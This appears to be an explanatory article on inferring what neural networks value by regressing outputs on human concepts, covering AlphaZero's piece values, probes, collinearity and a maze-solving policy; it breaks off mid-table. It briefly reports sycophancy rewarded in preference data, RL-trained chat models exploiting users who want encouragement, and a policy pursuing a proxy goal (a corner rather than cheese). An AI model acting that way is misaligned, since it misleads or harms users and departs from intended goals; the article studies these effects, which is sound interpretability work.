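# Inferring what a neural network values by regression on human concepts, and how the inference goes wrong

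## What does it mean to regress a network's outputs on human concepts?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters through small corrections over many examples. No programmer writes down what the finished network should favour, so researchers must infer it from the network's behaviour. In one common method, they collect many inputs, record the network's output for each, score each input on properties that people understand, and fit a linear equation that predicts the outputs from the scores. This equation is called a *concept regression*. Its weights do not necessarily show how much the network values each property, although they are easy to read that way.

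### Outputs and concepts

The output has to be a number, or something we can convert into one. Game-playing networks output a number directly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, contains a network that estimates the game's result from the current position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

A reward model, which is a network trained on human or AI judgments to score responses, also supplies an output to regress. Its score is a single number computed from a prompt and a response (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). Developers use these scores to train another model or select its output. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) uses such scores to compare the values of ten reward models built on two families of language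 model. When the models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, those built on Meta's Llama ranked words of achievement such as "success" relatively high, while those built on Google's Gemma did the same for words of attachment such as "love".

A language model's choice between option A and option B doesn't come with a score, so researchers repeat the question and count how often the model picks A.

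The concepts are the regression's predictors. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as any function, specified in advance, from the network's input to a number. One of their examples returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise; another returns a graded score for how freely the pieces can move. For text, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, counted question marks and cautious phrases, and had a language model rate each response for harmful encouragement from 1 to 10. Any rule that yields a number meets McGrath and colleagues' definition, whether or not the number has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its name suggests.

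### The equation

With *k* concepts the regression reads:

output = b₀ + b₁ × concept₁ + b₂ × concept₂ + … + bₖ × conceptₖ + remainder

The intercept b₀ is the predicted output when every concept score is zero. Each of the other b's is a *coefficient*, the predicted change in output when that concept's score rises by one unit and the other listed concepts stay the same. The remainder is the actual output minus the predicted output. The standard method, ordinary least squares, is to choose the b's that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible.

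Suppose a reward model has scored four responses, and the two concepts are whether each response agrees with the user and how long it is.

| Response | Agrees with user | Length (hundreds of words) | Reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4.25 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6.75 |

Least squares gives reward = −1.75 + 1.0 × agreement + 2.5 × length. A plain comparison of averages would credit agreement with 3.5 points, since the agreeing responses average 5.5 and the others 2. But the agreeing responses are also a hundred words longer on average, and the equation attributes 2.5 points of the gap to length, which leaves 1.0 for agreement. "Holding the others fixed" refers only to this arithmetic on existing responses, not to an experiment in which someone changes a response's stance while keeping its length.

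*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) applied the same reading to human preferences. It used 23 features of paired responses to predict which response people preferred, and concluded that the data rewarded matching the user's beliefs, "all else equal". The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out preferences, about as many as a neural network with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. But "all else" covers only the other 22 features, and a coefficient averages over very different cases. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) returned to the question with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

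Coefficients also depend on units. If the table gave length in words rather than hundreds of words, its coefficient would shrink from 2.5 to 0.025 and nothing else would change. Researchers therefore often *standardise* the variables by dividing each concept score, and usually the output, by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. In the example, the standardised coefficients are 0.23 for agreement and 0.82 for length, which are at least on the same scale.

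How well the equation fits as a whole is the business of *R²*, the share of the variation in the output that it accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared remainders) ÷ (sum of squared differences between each output and the average output)

R² is 1 for an equation that predicts perfectly and 0 for one that always predicts the average. Here it is 1 − 0.25/18.75, or about 0.99, but this is weak evidence that the equation would predict new responses well, because the computer chose three numbers to fit only four responses. Careful studies therefore compute R² on inputs not used in the fitting.

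Even a correctly estimated R² depends on the inputs as well as the network. Eshuijs and colleagues trained eleven chat models in three settings, with rewards from a language model that played a user and rated each reply (a prompted judge, so not a reward model in the usual sense). For users who wanted encouragement, they regressed the reward on a score for exploitative behaviour. In political conversations, where that score measured siding with the user's politics, R² was 0.65. In therapy conversations, where it measured encouragement of a harmful habit, R² was 0.05, and adding simple features of the text raised it only to 0.24. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that the models may simply have produced safer responses in the therapy setting, so the low R² does not show that the judge hardly rewarded harm there. A concept that barely varies across the inputs cannot account for much of the variation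 in the output, however strongly the output would respond if the concept did vary.

When the output is a choice between two options, A and B, the left side of the equation becomes the logarithm of the odds of picking A, and the method is called logistic regression. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had language models choose between pairs of options, for example two drugs described as low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They coded the levels as −1, 0 and 1 and used the differences between the two drugs as predictors. A coefficient of 0.69 on safety would mean that each extra step of safety for drug A doubles the odds of picking it. Over three subject areas and eight model settings, the fitted equations correctly predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems.

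That figure is weaker evidence for the coefficients than it seems. A rule that gave all four attributes the same weight was only 11% less accurate, and when quite different weights predict nearly as well, good prediction is weak evidence that any particular set of weights is right. Psychologists have known this pattern for decades. Dawes defended linear models with unoptimised weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*.

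### Concept regressions and probes

Two other procedures use much the same mathematics, and people easily confuse them with concept regression. Both use the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output.

A *concept probe* predicts a concept from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues trained such probes on AlphaZero, which has 16,384 activations at the end of each layer they studied, and separately regressed its evaluations on concepts. Both analyses involve king safety and include measures of fit, but those measures mean different things. A high R² for a probe shows that a linear formula can predict king safety well from the activations. It doesn't show whether the evaluation uses that information, and McGrath and colleagues add that a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept.

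A *preference probe* predicts measured preferences from activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) offered language models pairs of tasks and recorded which one each model chose to do. They used these choices to give every task a utility, a number that is higher for tasks that win more of their comparisons. Then they trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations that each task produced. On the open model Gemma-3-27B, predictions for unfamiliar tasks correlated with measured utilities at about 0.87. The fit uses no human concepts, so the probe can predict that a model will favour one task over another, but it can't be used to identify which property of the task makes the difference. Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the probe's readings shifted when a prompt changed the model's preferences, and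 whether adding the probe's direction to the activations changed the model's choices.

### Clinicians before networks

In the 1950s, before today's neural networks existed, psychologists applied concept regression to clinicians, whose reasoning was about as hard to inspect. They used the *lens model* of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who studied perception. In this model, a person uses several imperfect cues to judge something they cannot observe directly. One can then examine how each cue relates to the truth and to the person's judgment. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, Hammond brought the model to clinical judgment in 1955, drawing on a study in which ten clinicians estimated patients' intelligence from Rorschach inkblot tests. Regressions fitted to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients predicted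 the same clinician's judgments of 39 others, with a median correlation of 0.85.

Later studies often had no correct answer to compare against, so they dropped the half of the lens model that concerns the truth and modelled only the judge. A regression of a reward model's scores usually has the same form. It can describe how the scores vary with length or agreement, but not how they should vary.

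Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, examined what such an equation does and does not describe. Two of his judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each person. A weighted sum of the nine correlated at 0.95 with one judge's ratings and at 0.83 with the other's. Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine items by importance. Only one judge's points agreed closely with the weights Hoffman derived from the regression. Freedman and Toni found a similarly mixed result in their experiments with language models, where the attribute named as decisive in a model's output matched the one with the largest fitted contribution 61% of the time.

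Hoffman thought a regression could predict judgments closely without describing how the judges made them. Two different formulas can give identical answers, as X + Y and the square root of X² + 2XY + Y² do for positive numbers, so no number of judgments could show which one a judge was using. He called a regression a *paramorphic* representation of judgment, a term he borrowed from mineralogy. Mineralogists call calcite a *paramorph* of aragonite because the two have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures.

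One of Hoffman's cases shows how hard it is to infer a person's reasoning from an equation that predicts their judgments. A psychologist described a complex way of rating sociability in which some test scores mattered only in combination or at the extremes. Hoffman built an equation to match this description, and it correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. The psychologist's reasoning may have been simpler than it felt, or a different complex equation may have been needed. The second explanation is plausible because *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of another well-known set of clinicians' judgments, found nonlinear models that fitted better than the linear one. Hammond also became more critical of regression. In 1964 he and his colleagues called clinicians' inferences "nearly identical with the multiple-regression procedure",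 but by 1996, Dhami and Mumpower report, he counted his emphasis on regression among his sins.

Hoffman gave a sharper warning about single coefficients. A cue can get a substantial weight even if the judge never saw it. Suppose one cue correlates at 0.4 with the judgments, a second does not correlate with them at all, and the two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. The standardised coefficients are then 0.8 and −0.57. The second cue gets a negative weight because it helps cancel out the part of the first cue that is unrelated to the judgments.

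### Three meanings of "the network values X"

Hoffman's unseen cue shows why it is useful to distinguish three meanings of "the network values X". It may mean that the coefficient on X is large, which is a fact about an equation fitted to certain inputs. It may mean that the output is *sensitive* to X, so that changing X alone would change the output. Or it may mean that X is part of the network's *learned objective*, which is whatever its behaviour promotes across situations, including ones unlike those it was trained on.

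A regression can give a large coefficient to a cue that never reached the judge, so a large coefficient doesn't guarantee that the judgments were sensitive to the cue. Sensitivity to a concept also doesn't guarantee that the network aims for it. A chess network's estimate may rise when its side gains a queen only because extra queens usually lead to wins. And a regression can miss sensitivity to X if the inputs hardly vary in X.

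Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A regression checked on new inputs is enough to support a claim about the coefficient. A claim about sensitivity requires an intervention. Freedman and Toni deleted one attribute from the description of both options, or set it to "medium" for both, and asked the model again. In the setting they examined most closely, disturbing the attributes that the regression ranked higher changed more choices. The most informative cases are the 314 in which the model named one attribute as decisive and the regression identified another. Deleting the attribute identified by the regression changed the choice 59% of the time, against 36% for the attribute the model had named. The fitted weights therefore did reflect something that mattered to the choices. Freedman and Toni call this a weak and local disposition, and they do not show that it extends beyond a small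 class of artificial choices between two options, as a claim about a learned objective would require.

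## What did the regression of AlphaZero's chess evaluations show?

Chess is a good place to test concept regression because players already agree roughly on what the pieces are worth. Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) traces this scale to the Modenese school of the eighteenth century. AlphaZero's training included neither the scale nor any human games. When McGrath and colleagues regressed its evaluations on piece counts, they could therefore compare the weights with a known scale before turning to concepts that have no such scale, such as king safety.

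### Fitting the evaluations

AlphaZero's network outputs an estimate of the game's result, called the value, and a probability for each possible next move. A search procedure applies the network to many possible continuations before the program picks a move. McGrath and colleagues studied the network alone, so their results describe its evaluations before any search.

They drew positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive of human chess, removed duplicates, and sampled 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 for testing. They also had copies of the network saved at intervals over a million training steps, and for each copy they fitted

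predicted value = tanh(b₀ + b₁ × concept₁ + … + bₖ × conceptₖ)

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It is a natural choice because the network's own value output passes through tanh in its last step, but it makes the effect of a coefficient depend on the rest of the position. If a pawn has a weight of 0.2, one extra pawn raises the prediction from 0 to about 0.20 in an otherwise level position, but only from 0.76 to 0.83 for a player who is already five pawns ahead. Ratios between weights are easier to interpret. If a queen has nine times the weight of a pawn, the model predicts the same value for a player with an extra queen as for one with nine extra pawns.

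### Recovering the piece values

One fit used only five concepts, the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. It left out positions where all five were zero. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights, measured in pawns, had settled close to the conventional values. In McGrath and colleagues' 2022 journal version of the study, this result holds on average over three separate training runs.

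The agreement with human piece values is some validation of the method. Nothing in AlphaZero's training pushed it towards those values, and a regression that ranked knights above queens would have had no credibility. But the test is fairly loose, because human values vary. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports that published values range from 8.5 to 10 pawns for the queen and from 4.5 to 5.5 for the rook. The test is also easy, because a program can count pieces without error and an extra piece usually has a large effect on who wins. Success with queens is therefore limited evidence that the method will work for king safety.

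The agreement also depends partly on how error is measured. McGrath and colleagues minimised absolute errors instead of the usual squared ones because they found that squared errors "systematically underestimated piece weights". Suppose, for example, that one side is a queen ahead in ten positions, and that the network's value is 0.9 in nine of them and 0 in the tenth, where the opponent is about to recapture. If the regression must predict the same value for all ten, predicting the median, 0.9, minimises the total absolute error, while predicting the mean, 0.81, minimises the total squared error. With no intercept, the queen's weight inside the tanh would be 1.47 using absolute errors and 1.13 using squared errors. It is only a guess that such positions caused the underestimates, although McGrath and colleagues did find half-finished queen exchanges among the largest errors of one of their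 probes.

Calling a weight an underestimate requires some idea of the right value, presumably the textbook one here, so the match with the textbook is not a fully independent check. This is probably a small problem for piece values. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, tried both kinds of error on the network inside Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Squared errors gave slightly lower values, but both sets were close to the conventional ones.

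A later experiment is better evidence that the fitted weights depend on what a network has learned, because the researchers knew what they had hidden from the network. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson retrained Stockfish's network after removing every position in which only one player had a queen, and the queen's fitted value fell by about half a pawn. Removing positions in which only one player had a pair of bishops lowered the fitted value of the second bishop. The queen's value fell only modestly, presumably because the network inferred most of a queen's worth from the positions that remained.

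### Material first, king safety later

The other AlphaZero fit used six scores from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine whose evaluation function programmers wrote by hand. *Material* adds up predefined piece values, which change as the game goes on. *Imbalance* compares the mix of pieces on each side and rewards, for example, a pair of bishops. *Mobility* depends on how many squares the pieces attack, and *space* on how many safe squares a player has near the centre. *Threats* covers features such as undefended pieces. *King safety* depends on the attackers near the king, the pawns sheltering it and several other features. McGrath and colleagues standardised all six scores.

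In the journal version, the weights on material and space differ significantly from zero after only 2,000 training steps. The weights on king safety, threats and mobility do so only after 8,000 steps, and they grow substantially from 32,000 onwards. In the 2021 version, material appears at 16,000 steps, and space appears late with a low weight. That version also reports a small negative weight on imbalance, whereas in the journal version this weight becomes slightly different from zero at 32,000 steps and then returns to roughly zero. Even the negative weight does not show that the network evaluates bishop pairs negatively, because overlap between imbalance and material can be enough to produce it.

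In both versions, the regression weight on material rises before the weights on king safety, threats and mobility. This is the study's most secure finding. The positions, concept scores and formula are the same at every stage of training, so any change in the weights must come from a change in the network's outputs. All the weights can rise together as the network learns to separate winning from losing positions and its outputs spread out from zero, but that would not explain why material rises before king safety.

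Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, examined samples of 100 games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The copy at 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the copy at 16,000, and he thought it had a solid grasp of material where the earlier copy's was crude. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps he saw the main improvement in king safety, which came up again between 64,000 and 128,000. His judgments, based only on the games, put the concepts in the same order as the regression did.

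The sizes of the weights are harder to interpret than their order. McGrath and colleagues report no R² for the fit, so it is unclear how much of the evaluation the six concepts leave unexplained. For Stockfish's network, Pálsson and Björnsson regressed the evaluations on the concepts in the engine's handwritten evaluation function, and report that these explained less than half of the variation. Their breakdown by concept adds up to about three quarters, which is hard to reconcile with that figure, but either number leaves a good part of the variation unexplained.

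Pálsson and Björnsson estimated how much each concept contributed to R², averaged over the possible combinations of the other concepts. King safety contributed 0.086 for the handwritten function and only 0.019 for the network. These figures measure the contribution of Stockfish's formula for king safety, which is only one way of scoring the concept, so the lower figure doesn't show that king safety matters less to the network's evaluation. In positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, they found that the handwritten function often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately, and that the network was more realistic. They concluded that the network had a better way of judging king safety.

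### Does AlphaZero value a queen at nine pawns?

Over positions from human games with unequal piece counts, the weighted piece count closest to AlphaZero's evaluations gives a queen about nine times the weight of a pawn. ChessBase, the company whose archive supplied the positions, told its readers in 2021 that the regression estimated "what AlphaZero values in a position". On that reading, AlphaZero values a queen at about nine pawns, which is a less exact statement of the result.

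The queen's weight depends on which positions are sampled and which concepts are included in the regression. Pálsson and Björnsson split their data by stage of the game and found that the other pieces lose value relative to pawns as the game goes on, so a sample with more endgames would give the queen a lower weight relative to pawns. A queen also usually brings mobility and threats, and when piece counts are the only predictors, her weight includes the usual benefit of both. If mobility were also a predictor, the weight would describe an extra queen that brings no extra mobility, which is strange to imagine. For a related reason, Pálsson and Björnsson left Stockfish's material and imbalance scores out of one of their fits, since the piece counts already captured much of the same information.

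The ratio is also an average over thousands of positions, and even an accurate average can be a poor guide to what a queen is worth in a particular position. Tang and colleagues define a piece's value in a given position as the change in an engine's evaluation after removing that piece. They computed this with Stockfish 17 for millions of pieces in positions from grandmaster games, and trained a network to predict the results. For two black bishops on the same square in different games, the network predicted values of 4.53 and 9.50 pawns. One bishop was stuck behind a wall of pawns and the other was part of an attack. A simpler model that was given only the type, colour and square of the piece predicted 5.39 for both. The better model was still off by about 0.65 pawns on average for one set of games, so its figures are rough, but the gap between the bishops is much larger.

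A queen's value of nine pawns depends partly on how much a pawn is worth. Tomašev and colleagues trained a new AlphaZero for each of nine altered sets of chess rules, and estimated piece values under each set and under the ordinary rules. In Torpedo chess, pawns can move one or two squares from anywhere on the board. In Pawn-sideways chess, they can step left or right in addition to their ordinary moves. The last column below converts the queen's value from pawns to knights.

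| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Queen, in knights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 | 3.1 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 3.2 |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 3.2 |
| Pawn-sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 3.3 |

Between classical and Pawn-sideways chess, the queen's value falls by more than a third when measured in pawns but rises slightly when measured in knights. The simplest explanation is that the pawns became stronger. Tomašev and colleagues often saw AlphaZero exchange a knight or bishop for two pawns in Pawn-sideways chess, which fits the new values. They caution that the values are not a "gold standard", partly because AlphaZero's games are less varied than human ones and tend to last longer.

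These piece values come from a different regression than McGrath and colleagues' results, though the two look similar. Tomašev and colleagues had AlphaZero play 10,000 fast games against itself under each set of rules, and used piece counts to predict who won. The network's evaluations were not part of that regression. This kind of estimate doesn't require AlphaZero, either. According to Tang and colleagues, a 2025 study by Pav checked traditional piece values using logistic regression on a large sample of online games.

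The agreement with the textbook has a plainer explanation. AlphaZero's value output is trained to predict the results of games, and players with an extra queen usually win. If a network predicts results well, regressing its evaluations on piece counts should therefore give something like the textbook values. The fit shows that AlphaZero's evaluations track the connection between material and winning.

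### Looking for concepts inside the network

A regression on a network's outputs does not show whether the network computes anything like king safety internally. To find out, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict Stockfish's scores and 116 further concepts of their own from the network's activations. They did this for each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training. Each probe was linear and *sparse*, meaning that a penalty pushed most of its weights to zero. This made it harder for the probe itself to compute a concept from raw information about the position. For comparison, they trained probes on the board position alone, on the activations of the untrained network, and with random labels.

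Probes could predict many concepts from the trained network's activations. After 64,000 training steps, for example, they predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position from the tenth layer with an R² above 0.75. For many concepts, the probes began to improve sharply at around 32,000 steps, when the regression's weights on king safety, threats and mobility also started to rise. Probing and the regression are quite different measurements, so their agreement makes the order of learning more credible.

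The probes are less helpful for deciding which concepts affect the evaluation. Stockfish's imbalance score could be read from early layers but not from the last one, which McGrath and colleagues take as consistent with its near-zero weight in the regression. But Stockfish's material score also became harder to read from later layers as training went on, even though material strongly predicts the evaluation. A linear probe may miss a concept in later layers because the network has already used it, or because those layers store it in a form the probe can't detect.

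A probe that works on new positions may still be detecting something correlated with the concept rather than the concept itself, because the correlation usually holds in those positions too. The usual way to check is to change only the concept and see what happens, but chess concepts often can't be changed on their own, as McGrath and colleagues' example of a pinned queen shows.

Another way to check whether a readable concept matters is to measure how much weaker a player becomes when trained without it. Pálsson and Björnsson removed positions with a bishop-pair advantage from the training data of Stockfish's network, and the resulting player was 21.7 points weaker on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. Removing the corresponding positions for knight pairs lowered its rating by only 10.0 points, even though probes on the normal network detected the two concepts with nearly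 identical accuracy. Across six concepts, the accuracy of linear probes correlated at 0.69 with the loss in strength. Six concepts is a small sample, and removing positions may also have removed other useful information, but the bishop and knight results show that two concepts can be about equally easy to read from a network and still differ in how much they matter to its play.

Newer studies of chess-playing transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, give more reason to doubt that a model's moves depend on the concepts a probe can detect. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a model that plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.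 That could mean the deeper layers use concepts people have no names for. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches AlphaZero for such concepts, on the grounds that looking only for human ones limits what researchers can find.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested more directly whether the information a probe extracts influences the predicted move, using models that learn chess from sequences of moves. It compared the direction of change in the activations that would most alter the probe's output about the board with the direction that would most alter the predicted move. The two were almost at right angles, which suggests that the information the probe extracted had little influence on the move.

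*Playing Dumb* (2026) studied a model that imitates players of different strengths. The researchers retrained only the final step, which turns activations into moves, on positions involving a particular concept. Across 71 concepts, this recovered most of the difference between the model's weak and strong play. The improvement was largely specific to the concept used in the retraining, so the new final step had not just learned to play better in general. When the model imitated a weak player, its activations still held much of the information needed for a stronger move, but the original final step did not use it.

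## What happens when the concepts are correlated with each other?

Concepts that people find useful tend to be correlated. A chess player with an extra queen usually has more mobility too, and longer answers are often more detailed and polite. Strong correlation among the concepts in a regression is called *collinearity*, and it makes it hard to tell how much of the output to attribute to each concept. The regression can then predict well even though individual coefficients are far too large or too small, or have the wrong sign.

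### Dividing credit between two concepts

Suppose a network's output depends only on concept A and equals the score for A. A researcher who doesn't know this regresses the output on the scores for A and a second concept, B, which correlate at 0.9. Both scores are standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Only inputs on which A and B differ can show which of them matters, and at a correlation of 0.9 they rarely differ by much. The difference A − B has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2, compared with 2 for uncorrelated concepts. Now take an equation that wrongly gives the two concepts equal weight, 0.5A + 0.5B. Its error is 0.5(A − B), which has a variance of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The output's variance is 1, so R² is 0.95. The same arithmetic works for other wrong equations:

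| Equation | R² if A and B correlate at 0.9 | R² if they are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3A − 0.3B | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 0.5A + 0.5B | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.9B | 0.81 | −0.81 |

Someone reading the second equation would conclude that the network places negative value on B, and someone reading the third that it values A and B equally. Both equations predict almost perfectly on inputs where the correlation holds. On inputs where it doesn't, shown in the last column, the equation based on B alone has a negative R² because it does worse than always predicting the average.

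*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008), a review of regression methods, notes that collinearity can make predictions for new data unstable, particularly if the new data break the old correlation. Held-out inputs usually come from the same source as the inputs used for fitting, so they have the same correlations. Testing an equation on them is therefore a weak check on its coefficients.

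In this idealised example, least squares would still find the right answer, because only the first equation fits exactly. But real outputs depend on many things besides the listed concepts. If A accounted for only half of the output's variation, the correct equation would have an R² of 0.5 and the equal-weights equation 0.475. With 100 inputs, chance could produce a gap nearly that large.

### Why crude weights predict well

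Dawes measured how little the exact weights can matter for prediction. In one comparison, the task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten facts about each, such as test scores and ratings by their peers. The best possible weights for those 90 students gave predictions that correlated with their grades at 0.69, but the correlation was only 0.57 when regression weights were tested on students not used in the fitting. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only the signs in advance, and the correlations averaged 0.51.

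Regression does better when there is more data per predictor. With 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, regression predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with diagnoses on new cases, while equal-weight predictions had a correlation of 0.34. Dawes's rule is that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases.

Dawes explained the pattern with a "flat maximum", meaning that changing the weights near their best values hardly affects the predictions. He pointed out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.9, the two sums correlate at 0.99, so collinearity makes the maximum even flatter.

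An admissions office can benefit from this, but it makes a judge's values harder to learn from the weights. Dawes drew a similar lesson about models of human judges. Regressions fitted to people's judgments often predicted the true outcome better than the people did, and psychologists, including Dawes, had taken this as a sign that the regression captured a judge's underlying policy without the lapses. But for the graduate students' grades, the fitted models of judges had an average correlation of 0.50, and random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51. The judges' models could have done that well by capturing only which facts count in a student's favour. When concepts are strongly correlated, good prediction doesn't even guarantee that the signs are right, as the equation 1.3A − 0.3B shows.

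### The variance inflation factor

The usual measure of collinearity is the *variance inflation factor*, or VIF. To compute it for concept *j*, one regresses that concept on all the others and takes the resulting R², written R²ⱼ:

VIFⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 − R²ⱼ)

If the other concepts predict nothing about concept *j*, its VIF is 1. In the example, A accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variation in B, so the VIF of each concept is 1 ÷ 0.19, or about 5.3. The factor belongs to a longer formula, which O'Brien (2007) derives in *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors*:

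variance of bⱼ = VIFⱼ × (variance of the remainder) ÷ (sum of squared deviations of concept *j* from its mean)

The variance on the left describes how much the coefficient would vary if the researcher repeated the study with new samples. Its square root is the *standard error*. Suppose the researcher has 100 inputs, and the remainder has a variance of 1, as it would if A accounted for half of the output's variation. The standard error of each coefficient is then 0.23, compared with 0.10 if A and B were uncorrelated. The coefficient on B should be 0, but estimates of 0.2 or −0.2 would be ordinary.

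The errors in the two coefficients also tend to offset each other, because the data determine the sum of the coefficients well (standard error 0.10) and their difference badly (standard error 0.45). Predictions stay good because A and B are nearly equal on most inputs, so the prediction depends mainly on the sum of the coefficients.

O'Brien objects to treating a VIF above 4 or 10 as a sign of trouble, as researchers often do, because the VIF is only one part of the formula for a coefficient's variance. In one of his comparisons, a coefficient with a VIF of 20 has a variance about a third smaller than one with a VIF of 1.25, because its study has 397 cases rather than 100 and an R² of 0.90 rather than 0.40. O'Brien quotes the econometrician Goldberger, who noticed that textbooks devoted many pages to collinearity and few to small samples, and proposed giving the neglected problem a grand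 name, "micronumerosity".

People who study neural networks can reduce the standard error by collecting as many outputs as they like. With the 100,000 positions that McGrath and colleagues used, the standard error in the example would be 0.007. But Winship and Western (2016), in *Multicollinearity and Model Misspecification*, argue that a larger sample solves only part of the problem, because collinearity also magnifies small errors in the equation. Suppose something missing from the equation gives the remainder a correlation of 0.05 with B and none with A. If A and B were uncorrelated, this would raise B's coefficient from 0 to 0.05. At a correlation of 0.9, it raises B's coefficient to 0.26 and lowers A's from 1 to 0.76, however many inputs there are. A linear equation with a few human concepts is bound to misdescribe a network slightly, so for concept regression these magnified errors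 are probably a more serious problem than the standard error.

A low VIF doesn't mean a coefficient is reliable either. Kalnins and Praitis Hill (2023), in *The VIF Score. What is it Good For?*, point out that omitting a relevant variable from a regression can bias the coefficients on correlated variables while lowering their VIFs.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

The best-documented case of these problems in a trained network comes from a maze game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to steer a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. For some networks, the cheese was always in a small region at the top right of the maze, which for one network measured five squares by five. During training, heading for the cheese and heading for the corner were almost the same in behaviour and reward. In test mazes,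 where the cheese could be anywhere, the five-by-five network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

A team of researchers then tried to work out what determined whether the mouse went to the cheese or the corner. They looked at mazes with a *decision square*, a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. In their first post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), they used regression to predict whether the mouse reached the cheese, trying every reasonable measure they could think of for how close the cheese, the corner and the decision square were to each other. Four distances proved useful, and with these the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of held-out mazes, compared with 69.1% for always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese.

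Three of the coefficients had the expected signs. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if the cheese was far from the decision square, whether by walking distance or in a straight line, or if it was far from the corner. The fourth coefficient had an unexpected sign, with the mouse more likely to get the cheese the farther the decision square was from the corner. When this distance was the only predictor, its coefficient had the expected sign, but dropping the distance from the full equation clearly reduced accuracy.

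The regression is consistent with two explanations. The fourth distance may have improved the predictions by cancelling an irrelevant part of another distance, as Hoffman's unseen cue did, or the network may really have valued a distant corner less.

A reader, Dan Braun, warned the team against interpreting the coefficients of correlated features, because even the sign could be misleading. He suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the coefficients changed on different data. The team replied with a longer analysis, which also appears in the paper that followed the post, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The team ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those that had no decision square or had cheese inside the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, always predicting "cheese" was right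 71.4% of the time.

They tested 11 features one at a time, and six beat this baseline. All six were distances and all had negative coefficients, as one would expect if closeness encourages the mouse to go for the cheese. Then they fitted all six together:

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all six | Coefficient with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.522 | −1.405 |
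| Cheese to 5×5 region, straight line | 77.5% | 0.282 | – |
| Cheese to corner square, steps | 73.2% | 1.142 | – |
| Cheese to 5×5 region, steps | 73.5% | −0.003 | – |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | −1.200 | −0.577 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.523 | −0.516 |

(The paper prints the −0.523 without its minus sign, presumably by mistake, since its text counts this distance among those whose sign never changed.)

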